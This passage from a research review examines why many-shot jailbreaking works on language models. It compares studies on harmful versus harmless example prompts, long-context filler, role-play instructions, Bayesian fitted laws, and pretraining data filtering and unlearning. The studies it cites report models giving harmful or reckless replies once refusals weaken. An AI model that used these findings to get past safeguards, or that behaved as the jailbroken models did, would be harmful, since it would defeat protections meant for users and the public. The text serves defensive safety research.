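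| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

In the first row, the odds of a misaligned reply were about an eighth as high with 64 examples as with 2. The two-behaviour formula can't produce this drop, because more evidence for a reckless character should never lower the odds of that character. Simple versions of the new-learning reading have the same problem, since more training on reckless advice shouldn't make a model less reckless.

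Several explanations could fit these results. If all sixty-four examples are about money, the model might infer that the recklessness is confined to money, which would reduce its spread to other topics but leave financial answers as bad as before. Zhang and colleagues' penalty for redundant examples would also make the odds rise and then fall. Liu and colleagues report that refusals became more common in the longer prompts, so Gemini may have become better at recognising an attack as the evidence for one increased, which is the opposite of what the weakened-refusal reading predicts.

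This decline is weak evidence because the experiment used only one set of examples. The cause could be the particular examples that Liu and colleagues added, the length of the prompt, or the number of examples. The false-belief results rose at first and then stayed roughly level. Still, the decline raises doubt about whether the spread to unrelated questions and many-shot jailbreaking are the same phenomenon. The spread was strongest at two to eight examples, so we may learn little from it about many-shot jailbreaking, which needed dozens or hundreds in Claude 2.0.

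### Models that showed no gap

Gemini was unusually susceptible. In Grok 4.1, the gap between replies and documents was 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 for false beliefs. In Kimi K2.5, there was almost no gap for financial advice and one of about 6 points for false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies with either replies or documents as examples.

Those three results come from a small first screen with 32 replies per condition. If a model misbehaved 6% of the time, as Kimi did after false beliefs, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no misaligned replies among 32 independent ones. The screen is good evidence that these models don't behave like Gemini, but it could easily have missed a weak effect. Liu and colleagues also tested open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, some with as many as 128 examples, and found no consistent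 advantage for examples over documents. Most of these open models refused or became incoherent.

It is hard to say which reading these failures favour, though either explanation would be good news for developers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presumably learned in pretraining how a reckless adviser talks. If the revival reading is right, safety training must have made that character very improbable or taught the models not to treat such a prompt as evidence about themselves. If the new-learning reading is right, the models must have stopped learning this sort of behaviour from examples while still being able to learn useful things from them.

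### Ordinary instruction following

Liu and colleagues concede that their main pattern fits a less dramatic explanation, which is that assistants are trained to follow instructions. If the prompt tells a model to continue the behaviour in the examples, it will give harmful replies after harmful examples and safe replies after safe ones. If the prompt tells it only to consult some documents, it will do neither. This explanation doesn't require a hidden character to survive safety training or the model to learn anything new about recklessness.

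The explanation is most convincing where the prompt contained an explicit instruction to continue. A higher-priority instruction could also cancel the effect. Liu and colleagues used a system message (where a developer sets the rules for a conversation) to tell Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence, and misaligned replies fell from 40–56% to zero. The plain examples, which are closer to a many-shot prompt, contained no instruction to continue. But a run of answers followed by an empty space implies fairly clearly that another answer of the same kind should follow.

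Instruction following doesn't fully explain Grok's behaviour, because Grok obeyed the instruction when the bad advice was in its own earlier turns but almost always ignored the instruction when the advice came from a tool. A model may give some sources more authority than others, or it may treat only its own past behaviour as a guide to what it is like. It is hard to distinguish these explanations from replies alone.

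If instruction following explains the result, the model is still using what it learned in pretraining about how reckless people talk. But the result is then much weaker evidence that safety training left intact a harmful character that the right prompt can bring out, because a well-behaved assistant playing a role as instructed would produce the same replies.

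## Experiments with harmless or meaningless context: does length alone weaken refusals?

Liu and colleagues found that Gemini misbehaved after examples of harmful advice but not after examples of sensible advice. But most of their prompts were short, and refusals might still fail in long prompts regardless of their content. Harmless or meaningless filler is a good way to test this, because it contains no bad behaviour for a model to recognise or learn.

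### Filler in place of harmful examples

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test. They chose 50 harmful requests that models had refused when nothing else was in the prompt, and placed up to 128,000 tokens of other text before each one. This text consisted of harmful questions and answers, harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless dummy Latin. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful.

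The Llama models generally gave as many harmful answers after harmless or meaningless text as after harmful examples, and often more. Repeating a single harmless example many times also weakened refusals. Kim and colleagues infer that long prompts make the models generally more inclined to respond.

To separate length from the number of examples, they compared prompts of equal length with different numbers of examples. At full length, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers 80–88% of the time, whether the prompt contained 128 long harmful examples or 2,048 short ones. This doesn't favour the weakened-refusal reading, though, because in the theory of Wolf and colleagues, evidence for the ill-behaved component builds up with each sentence, so the total amount of harmful text should matter more than the number of examples.

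In the detailed results, longer prompts did not consistently weaken refusals more, and prompts of equal length did not weaken them equally, as they should have if length were the main cause. Harmful answers typically peaked in fairly short prompts, then became rarer, and in some models became common again near the maximum length. After harmless examples, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers about 90% of the time in short prompts, never at half the maximum length, and 33% of the time at full length. At full length, it gave them 85% of the time after harmful examples and 95% after dummy prose. In Llama-3.1-8B, no filler produced a rate much above 5% at full length.

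At the same length, the effect also varied with the topic of the examples. At full length, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers 43% of the time after examples about discrimination, compared with 78–100% after examples on each of the other five topics. Discrimination was also the least effective topic in Qwen2.5-14B, and the examples that failed to carry over to deception in tests by Anil and colleagues were about discrimination too. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, examples about psychological harm were the least effective, so the pattern for discrimination may be a coincidence.

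### The instruction that came with the filler

Every prompt with harmless or meaningless filler also opened with an instruction to play an unrestricted role. The instruction did little by itself in Llama-3.1-70B, which gave harmful answers only 3% of the time without filler. The filler therefore had an effect, but perhaps only because it made the model more likely to follow the instruction. For example, a run of answered questions could look like confirmation that the assistant had accepted its role. Dummy Latin can't have worked that way, so some of the effect remains unexplained.

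Kim and colleagues also tried a neutral instruction that asked the model to be a helpful chatbot, but only with harmful examples. In their six larger models, the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 10% until the prompts reached full length. It then rose to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and 22% in Qwen2.5-14B, but was 4% or less in the other three. They did not include harmless filler with the neutral instruction, which would have been the most useful test.

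For Qwen2.5-7B, the two-behaviour formula predicts a late jump very similar to the one observed. The model's rate was 1.6% with 128 examples, 10% with 256 and 92% with 512. In log odds, it rose by about 0.015 per example over the first interval and 0.018 over the second, which is close to a straight line. Evidence that accumulates steadily can therefore look like a sudden breakdown at a certain length when each test doubles the length of the prompt. The formula fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, since that model's rate fell from 6% to 4% and then rose to 78%.

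### Reconciling the results with the 2024 study

In the tests by Anil and colleagues, the content of the examples mattered. One possible reason they disagree with Kim and colleagues is that the two groups used different measures. Kim and colleagues counted answers that a judge considered harmful, whereas the power law of Anil and colleagues describes the probability of answers written in advance. These measures can give different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, prepared harmful answers grew steadily more probable as examples were added, while answers judged harmful stayed near zero over most of the range. Text tends to become easier to predict as the context grows, so part of any smooth curve in log-probabilities may be unrelated to safety.

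But Anil and colleagues also counted the harmful replies that Claude 2.0 gave, and these rose with the number of examples too, so the measure can't account for the whole disagreement. Judged answers also have a weakness. Kim and colleagues asked the judge mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a muddled reply that contained no refusal could have counted as harmful. The judge was 96% accurate on a sample of questions and answers from existing collections, but replies at the end of a 128,000-token prompt may be harder to classify.

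A better explanation is that the newer models had been trained against the attack. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the models were fine-tuned on examples of safe behaviour that followed demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in the prompt. A long run of harmful answers would then encourage a Llama model to continue the pattern, but it would also resemble the attacks that the model had learned to resist. Harmless filler would do neither. Harmful and harmless prompts could therefore be about equally effective even though the content of the examples mattered a great deal.

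A comparison with the Llama-3.1-8B base model supports this. In the base model, harmful examples led to more harmful answers than harmless ones did. In the version trained as an assistant, they led to fewer, because harmful examples had become less effective and harmless ones more effective. Training had evidently taught the model to resist prompts with harmful examples, but not prompts in general. It is less clear why harmless examples became more effective. Assistants are trained to follow instructions, so the instruction to play an unrestricted role may have influenced the assistant more than the base model. The comparison covers one small model, and its training as an assistant involved much more than safety.

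Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may also matter. They took most of theirs from public collections, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. If the attack depends on harmful text that the model hasn't seen before, familiar examples would do little more than lengthen the prompt. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model both kinds.

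### Prompts with no instruction to misbehave

Dai and Patel avoided the problem of the added instruction by presenting their examples as earlier turns of an ordinary conversation, without telling the model how to behave. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% of harmful requests. The table shows how this rate changed with 64 examples.

| Share of harmful examples | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
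|---|---|
| One quarter | −10.5 |
| One half | +7.0 |
| Three quarters | +17.0 |

All three conversations were far longer than the request alone, but the mostly harmless one made the model safer. Dai and Patel also rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, and kept the examples roughly equal in length. Compliance in the three susceptible models still rose with the share of harmful examples, so differences in length or style don't explain the pattern.

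In other tests, content also mattered. Zhang and colleagues put eight examples in the prompt and found that GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 12% of text attacks when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and to 36% when all of them were. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that irrelevant filler had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B than filler related to the request.

Harmless examples can still weaken refusals in some models. Dai and Patel tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of its training. After supervised training alone, adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This effect disappeared after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The earlier version apparently treated refusal as part of its general cooperativeness, so examples of an assistant helping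 with anything made it more likely to help with everything. That effect comes from what the examples showed. Attributing it to length would require finding the same effect with text in which nobody helps anyone.

### Long prompts and failing abilities

A model that handles long prompts badly may do everything worse, including refusing. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured both refusals and abilities. The researchers gave four models harmful tasks and comparable harmless ones to carry out as agents, working in several steps with software tools. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

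| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% (the paper gives both figures) | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly at first, then rose near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

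Refusals therefore rose in some models and fell in others, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that length weakens them. Grok comes closest to the predicted pattern, but it had also lost the ability to do the tasks, so its failure to refuse did not lead to competent harmful answers. DeepSeek provides better support for the idea that length weakens refusals, because with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less often and performed a little better on harmful tasks.

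The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is not evidence of better safety either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals in long prompts, and a model might well decline a task it can no longer follow. They also found that agents sometimes began a harmful task and refused only after using a tool. In Grok, these late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as the padding grew, so long prompts may delay a refusal without preventing it.

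These results apply only loosely to many-shot jailbreaking. Most of them come from prompts with padding after the task, which separated the request from the model's answer. A many-shot prompt puts the examples first and the request last. When Hadeliya and colleagues placed the padding before the task, both models they compared lost ability more slowly.

Length seems to weaken refusals less in newer models when a request is plainly harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that they generally still refused such requests. They refused less often when they had to infer the harmful aim from material scattered through the prompt, particularly in longer prompts. The models could often infer the aim, so the failure was mostly in not refusing once they had. More time to reason helped somewhat. Length can therefore still matter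 in current models, but a many-shot prompt normally ends with an explicit request, which is easier for them to refuse.

Some models' refusals probably become unreliable in long prompts, and harmless text can probably add to the effect of an instruction to misbehave. But weakened refusals are a poor general explanation of many-shot jailbreaking. They can't explain why harmful examples are more effective than harmless ones of similar length when the prompt contains no such instruction, or why Claude 2.0 insulted people who had asked innocent questions.

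### Is a weakened refusal a kind of revival?

When filler makes a refusal fail, any dangerous knowledge in the answer must come from the model's training, as it must when the examples are about another subject. In terms of knowledge, weakened refusal therefore implies a form of revival, even if the filler did not select anything.

*LongSafety* (2025) suggests that a long text about a safety issue could activate harmful knowledge that the text never mentions. This would revive pretraining behaviour without any examples of bad behaviour, but the evidence is thin. In two of the cases it describes, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B followed a harmful instruction placed before a long text but responded safely when the instruction came after it. The text was the same in both positions, so activated knowledge can't explain the difference. Distraction, which *LongSafety* also proposes, explains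 it better.

A model that stops refusing can give a harmful answer without drawing on a bad character from pretraining. Developers train assistants to answer questions fully and politely, so if only the refusal fails, the model will answer a harmful question in the same way. Its disposition to answer will then have come largely from later training. The tone of the answers could help to distinguish this case from one in which a bad character has returned, but Kim and colleagues recorded only whether the answers were harmful.

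Chen and colleagues report that harmful examples gradually move the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal. They interpret this as something like fine-tuning, which would be new learning, but it could also be described as refusal weakening. To show that length is responsible, an experimenter would have to find the same movement after harmless text of equal length.

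## Models before and after safety training compared

Comparing a model with a copy from before its safety training reveals more about what the training left in place than the trained model's answers alone. Arora and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, first with small models they trained from scratch and then with a Llama model. They conclude that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely at the start of a prompt but doesn't stop examples from bringing it out. This is the most direct argument that many-shot jailbreaking revives pretraining behaviour, but some of their measurements don't fit it.

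### The fitted law

Arora and colleagues start from the two-behaviour formula and multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, K:

**log posterior odds = log prior odds + K × n × log(P+/P−)**

K is there because real examples contain many words and differ in how much they reveal. If w is the posterior probability of the harmful behaviour, the probability that the model gives to the next harmful example is

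**w × P+ + (1 − w) × P−**

If the prior is low, the curve starts close to P− and, with enough examples, approaches its ceiling, P+. The prior determines how long the curve stays flat before it rises. K and the ratio P+/P− together determine how steeply it rises.

With P+ = 0.6, P− = 0.3 and a prior of 0.05, the curve starts at about 0.32 and approaches 0.6. If K is 1, the harmful behaviour becomes more likely than not at the fifth example, as in the earlier calculation. If K is 0.1, this takes 43 examples. Cutting the prior to 0.0001 then raises the number to 133, so the attacker needs 90 more examples, compared with nine more when K is 1.

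The law makes the dispute testable. If safety training changes only the prior, fitting the law before and after training should give different priors but the same P+, P− and K.

### Small models with five known sources

Arora and colleagues first experimented with the kind of artificial language that Xie and colleagues had invented. Its text came in equal amounts from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The researchers trained models with 1 to 16 layers (8 to 114 million parameters) on this text, using about the same amount of computation for each.

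Each prompt consisted of short sequences from one source, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. Models with one or two layers did not learn from the examples. For the other models, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the training data. K tended to be higher when the examples were longer. The fitted values could therefore be interpreted roughly as intended in a case where the right answer was known.

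The models were then trained further on text from only one source. This stands in for safety training, since it favours one behaviour over the other four. The amount of further training ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. The 16-layer model's pretraining had lasted five passes, so at the upper end its further training was as long as its pretraining.

After a certain amount of further training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source. Larger models needed more training before the shift. Enough training also lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct symbols from the other four sources, even after many examples from those sources. In the law, this is a fall in P+, which Arora and colleagues interpret as damage to the model's knowledge of those sources.

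P+ fell after about the same amount of training in models of every size, but the prior took longer to change in larger models. The idea that training changes only the prior therefore doesn't seem to fit larger models any better than small ones, and may fit them worse. An earlier version of the experiment suggested the opposite, but Arora and colleagues attribute most of that result to small models that had not finished learning in pretraining.

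### Preference training changes more

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one to prefer and one to avoid. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the other from one of the remaining four. DPO lowered the models' probabilities for correct symbols from all five sources, including the favoured one.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred text because it rewards a model for making that text more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives both texts a probability of 0.2. If training lowers the preferred text to 0.1 and the rejected text to 0.01, the preferred text is now ten times as probable as the rejected one, even though the model is less likely to produce it than before.

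These experiments contradict the claim that later training changes only the prior, although this is roughly true for small amounts of supervised training. Larger amounts lower P+ for the discouraged sources, and DPO changes P+ for every source. Lowering P+ hinders an attacker far more than lowering the prior does, as in the earlier worked example.

The fitted numbers are also less reliable after further training. Arora and colleagues measure error as the typical distance between the curve and the data, divided by the average value of the data. The Bayesian law's average error was 0.028 for the pretrained models, 0.070 after supervised training and 0.085 after DPO. The errors of rival curves grew about as much, so DPO apparently changed the shape of the data in a way none of the curves captures.

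The small models are also only a loose analogy for safety training. All five sources were equally common, whereas harmful behaviour is a small part of most pretraining text, and none of the models learned to refuse anything. The content of the training data may matter as well as the amount. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* reports that 500 conversations written by Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed misalignment in a test model more than 500 examples from either of two public safety collections did.

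### Llama before and after training as an assistant

Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained as an assistant. They tested both on harmful requests from HarmBench, two harmless question sets, and yes-or-no questions about three unpleasant personality types. The prompts were up to about 8,000 tokens long.

The Instruct model had lower fitted priors than the base model for all four unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples, the posterior probability of each behaviour approached 1 in both models. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest that developers may still use too little computation for later training, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior.

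An appendix gives the other fitted numbers, which also changed. The table's ranges for the personality tests cover both the unpleasant trait and its opposite.

| Test | P+, base | P+, Instruct | K, base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
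| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Common-sense statements (CREAK) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.399 | 0.222 |

On the personality questions, guessing would give 0.5. The base model's ceiling (P+) was only slightly higher, while the Instruct model's was close to 1. The ceiling also rose on common-sense statements, so later training more likely made Llama better at following any pattern in a prompt than greatly improved its knowledge of how psychopaths answer questions. Arora and colleagues report that the base model's performance degraded in these tests. P+ therefore reflects general competence as well as knowledge, and comparing it between a base model and an assistant can't isolate what safety training did.

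On HarmBench, the test closest to an ordinary jailbreak, P+ fell by more than half. We would expect such a drop if training had weakened the behaviour itself, or at least the model's tendency to continue it. Meta's training against many-shot prompts could explain the drop, in which case that training did more than lower a prior.

The changes in K are harder to interpret, because the evidence in each example depends on K multiplied by log(P+/P−), and the appendix doesn't list P−. On the personality tests, K fell by more than half, but this doesn't show that each example had less effect. The gap between P+ and P− could have grown at the same time, with little change in the slope.

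### What the HarmBench curve measured

The fall in P+ on HarmBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues measured the probability that Llama would begin its answer with the same agreeable phrase as every example answer. They did not measure whether it gave harmful answers. A compliant assistant could begin in many other ways, so a ceiling of 0.39 doesn't mean that it would refuse the remaining 61% of the time.

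A model can also copy the phrase and then refuse, as this same Instruct model did in the tests by Dai and Patel. Even when the phrase was a promise to help, the model used it in 51.5% of its refusals. Part of the rise in the HarmBench curve may therefore reflect copied wording rather than revived behaviour.

The law also fits HarmBench worst. For the Instruct model, the error was 0.19 on HarmBench and between 0.015 and 0.024 on the three personality tests. For Gemma 2B, the error on HarmBench was 1.21, so the typical error was larger than the average value the law was supposed to describe.

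The posterior approaches 1 partly because of how the law was fitted. To make the results easier to interpret, Arora and colleagues forced each behaviour's probability for its own examples to be higher than the corresponding probability for other examples. In a fit to a single behaviour, such as HarmBench, P+ therefore always exceeds P−, so every example counts in favour of the harmful behaviour and the posterior must approach 1 if the prompt is long enough. The data can affect only how soon that happens. A law fitted this way could not represent a safety-trained model that had stopped treating harmful examples as evidence.

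Such models probably exist. Ackerman and Panickssery removed most of the slope from this same Llama model by fine-tuning it. In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, even with 128 examples, and they suspect that OpenAI had trained it against many-shot attacks. Compliance could stay flat over 128 examples because the prior is very low or because the examples carry almost no weight.

The personality results are more convincing than the HarmBench result because they depend on a single "yes" or "no", and the Instruct model ended up giving the matching answer nearly every time. They show that ordinary assistant training in 2024 left Llama able to adopt an unpleasant character after enough examples, although the other fitted numbers did change.

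### Other curves fit about as well

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three alternatives that don't assume Bayesian inference: the power law from the 2024 many-shot study, a bounded version of that law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. The last column covers seven assistants from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Lower numbers are better.

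| Curve | Error, small models | Error when predicting from the first 5% of the curve, small models | Error, seven assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |

Most of the differences on the seven assistants were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law's best result is its prediction from the first 5% of the curve, where a theory closer to the truth should do better than a flexible curve. But the full law has more parameters than the data can determine, so the researchers assumed that some were equal, and the law's advantage depends on which ones. Equating different parameters raised the prediction error to 0.060, about the same as the power law's, and equating none raised it to 0.182, the highest of all.

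The Bayesian law's lead also disappeared when the researchers fitted slightly more data, the first 10% of each curve. Its average error was then 0.044, compared with 0.042 for the power law.

The close result matters because the power law is consistent with the view that the model learns something new from the prompt. Error often falls as a power law when a model trains on more data. If a prompt acts like training, as Chen and colleagues propose, it might produce the same curve.

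The power law fit some of the personality tests noticeably worse. For Llama 3.1 405B on psychopathy questions, its error was 0.018, compared with 0.010 for the Bayesian law and 0.009 for the logistic curve. Arora and colleagues argue that curves which level off at both ends describe real models better. They conclude that the simple mechanisms Anil and colleagues proposed must be wrong, because those mechanisms produce only power laws. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't favour Bayesian inference over a logistic curve that isn't based on any theory.

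The exact form of the Bayesian law is also uncertain. The law assumes that evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits the same kind of personality tests with evidence that grows more slowly. Arora and colleagues describe their results only as compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

### The law cannot register a new behaviour

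Even a perfect fit would not show where the behaviour came from. The law assumes that the model has a fixed set of behaviours and that examples only shift probability between them, so it cannot represent a behaviour learned from the prompt. Fitting it to such a behaviour would still produce a prior, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model had the behaviour before the prompt.

Suppose a simple program predicts the colour of balls drawn from a bag by counting them. After n red balls and no blue ones, it gives red a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% at the start, 75% after two balls and 90% after eight. The program contains no description of a mostly red bag. Yet the fitted law, with a prior of 0.4, P+ = 0.94, P− = 0.2 and K = 0.4, stays within six percentage points of the program's predictions for the first hundred balls. Anyone who saw only the curve might conclude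 that the program had a dormant "red bag" behaviour with a prior of 40%.

Small language models can behave like this program. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained models on urns filled with different mixtures of balls, and on similar tasks with linear rules and labelled items. They compared the models' predictions with those of two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the urns that appeared in training. The generalising predictor allows for any mixture, which in the urn task amounts to counting the balls in the prompt.

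Models trained on few different urns behaved like the memorising predictor. Those trained on a wider variety behaved like the generalising one and could handle urns that weren't in their training data. At intermediate levels of variety, longer training turned generalising models back into memorising ones. Since both predictors are Bayesian, Bayesian updating doesn't show whether a model is recalling something from training or working it out from the prompt.

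This also casts doubt on the artificial language as a test. Five sources offer little variety, so we would expect models trained on them to memorise. Xie and colleagues found that their models did fail on concepts missing from training. The assumption of a fixed stock may therefore hold for the small models of Arora and colleagues but not for Llama, whose training text was far more varied. This is only a suspicion, because the tasks differ, but it makes it risky to treat the two sets of experiments as supporting each other.

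The generalising predictor also has a prior, which is spread over every possible urn. Someone who thinks the jailbreak revives pretraining behaviour could therefore reply again that nothing this predictor predicts is really new. But if we accepted that reply, we could no longer infer anything from a low prior about what the model learned in pretraining.

The same problem limits the support from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), which tested language models on flips of a biased coin. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor priors, which is good evidence for the Bayesian description. But a coin can have any bias, so estimating it from a prompt is closer to learning from the flips than to recalling a particular coin.

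Experimenters can avoid the circularity by fixing the set of behaviours in advance. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models. Some of the prompts had no defined posterior, which happens when every source in the training data gives a prompt zero probability, because Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero. The models could still generalise by combining familiar parts. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this. Their experiments were small and did not involve harmful behaviour, but they show that an account limited strictly to a fixed set of behaviours can fail.

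The Llama comparison covers only two of the four models in the experiment described earlier, those whose pretraining data included the behaviour. Models whose pretraining data lacked it are needed to distinguish the two explanations, but no widely used assistant is known to have been trained without text about manipulative or hostile people.

### Later comparisons between stages of training

No one seems to have repeated the Llama comparison with the same law, but later work has compared models at different stages of training. Some of the results are hard to explain by a change in the prior alone. In tests by Kim and colleagues, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones in the Llama-3.1-8B base model but not in the assistant. Lowering a prior would have weakened both kinds of example without reversing their order.

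Dai and Patel's comparison of OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of training points to the same conclusion. Before DPO, 64 harmless examples would have raised the odds of compliance with a harmful request by nearly half. This effect disappeared after DPO, and reinforcement learning then lowered the overall rate of compliance without bringing the effect back.

The last stage therefore looks like a change in the prior. DPO, however, changed what the model inferred from an example of ordinary helpfulness, which is a change in likelihood. DPO also affected more than the prior in the small-model experiments. Dai and Patel did not test the OLMo base model, so the effect of supervised training is unknown.

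Other evidence suggests that models can keep knowledge they refuse to share. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) studied sensitive questions about culture in 26 models. Base models and models with only supervised training rarely refused. In the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions widened after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. In some cases a model refused even though the probabilities it gave to the possible answers matched data from human respondents. This fits the revival explanation as far as knowledge is concerned, but the study did not use many-shot prompts or requests for dangerous help.

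Outside safety, later training sometimes does more than select existing abilities. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gave base models and their trained versions up to 128 attempts at tasks requiring software tools. On some easier tasks, the trained model succeeded on the first attempt and the base model needed up to about 16, so training had mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On some harder tasks, the base model failed every time and the trained version eventually succeeded. The paper attributes this difference mainly to skills the base model lacked, such as writing a correctly formed instruction to a tool.

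But 128 failures don't prove that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 128 independent attempts in a row more than a quarter of the time. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a more practical distinction between making a reachable behaviour more reliable and making a new behaviour reachable. To apply this to prompts, experimenters would have to decide beforehand how many attempts or examples a behaviour can take and still count as reachable. A harmful behaviour that a base model shows once in a billion answers would then count as new if a prompt made it common, even though the model already gave it some probability.

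## Models that never learned the material, or had it removed

The Llama comparison did not include a model with no trace of the behaviour in its weights. Such models are the best available test of new learning, because if the behaviour appears after examples, the model must have learned it from the prompt. To make one, researchers can filter the material out of the pretraining text, which requires pretraining a model from scratch. They can also try to remove it from a finished model, which takes less compute but may only hide it.

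### Facts filtered out before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without specialist biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. The strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a trained classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and let the harmless ones back in. They compared these models with one of the same design trained on the unfiltered text.

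O'Brien and colleagues measured the gap with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous expertise. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the filtered ones about 34%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering left their general knowledge almost unchanged.

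The researchers then put sixteen other questions, with correct answers, before each test question. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. This result fits both revival and new learning, because the added answers don't contain the missing facts. None of these models had safety training, so weakened refusals can't have affected the comparison.

Further training gave a clearer sign that the facts were missing and not just hard for the models to retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on encyclopaedia articles about other subjects, and the models' scores on the biology test didn't change. They also suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen topic. Training on the same unrelated articles soon undid that suppression. This is a very pure form of revival,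 although it came from training and not from a prompt. The filtered models, by contrast, were substantially resistant even to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A prompt can therefore supply knowledge that a model's weights lack, as it would in the supermarket example if it included the recipe. But finding an answer in a passage is reading comprehension, which is much easier than working out a rule or a way of responding from examples.

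The result also counts against Chen and colleagues' view that reading examples is approximately equivalent to training on them. Reading one abstract helped the filtered models answer questions, which extensive training on the subject had mostly failed to do. However, the two tests used different questions, and a passage containing the exact answer is unusually direct help.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this problem in *UnUnlearning*, without running experiments. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose something it has learned. They argue that a user can supply the knowledge by describing it in the prompt, whether the model has unlearned the material or never saw it.

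Shumailov and colleagues separate basic facts from the ideas built out of them. Suppose a model knows that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants to stop the model from reasoning about tigers can delete that concept, but has to leave "big", "striped" and "cat" in place because the model needs them for other animals. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will have to screen prompts as well as training data.

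On this account, the prompt teaches something new, but only by combining parts that the model learned earlier. If the parts are missing too, a description should help much less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some support for this. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the pretraining text, and their models could repeat medical words from a prompt but almost always misused them. For example, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

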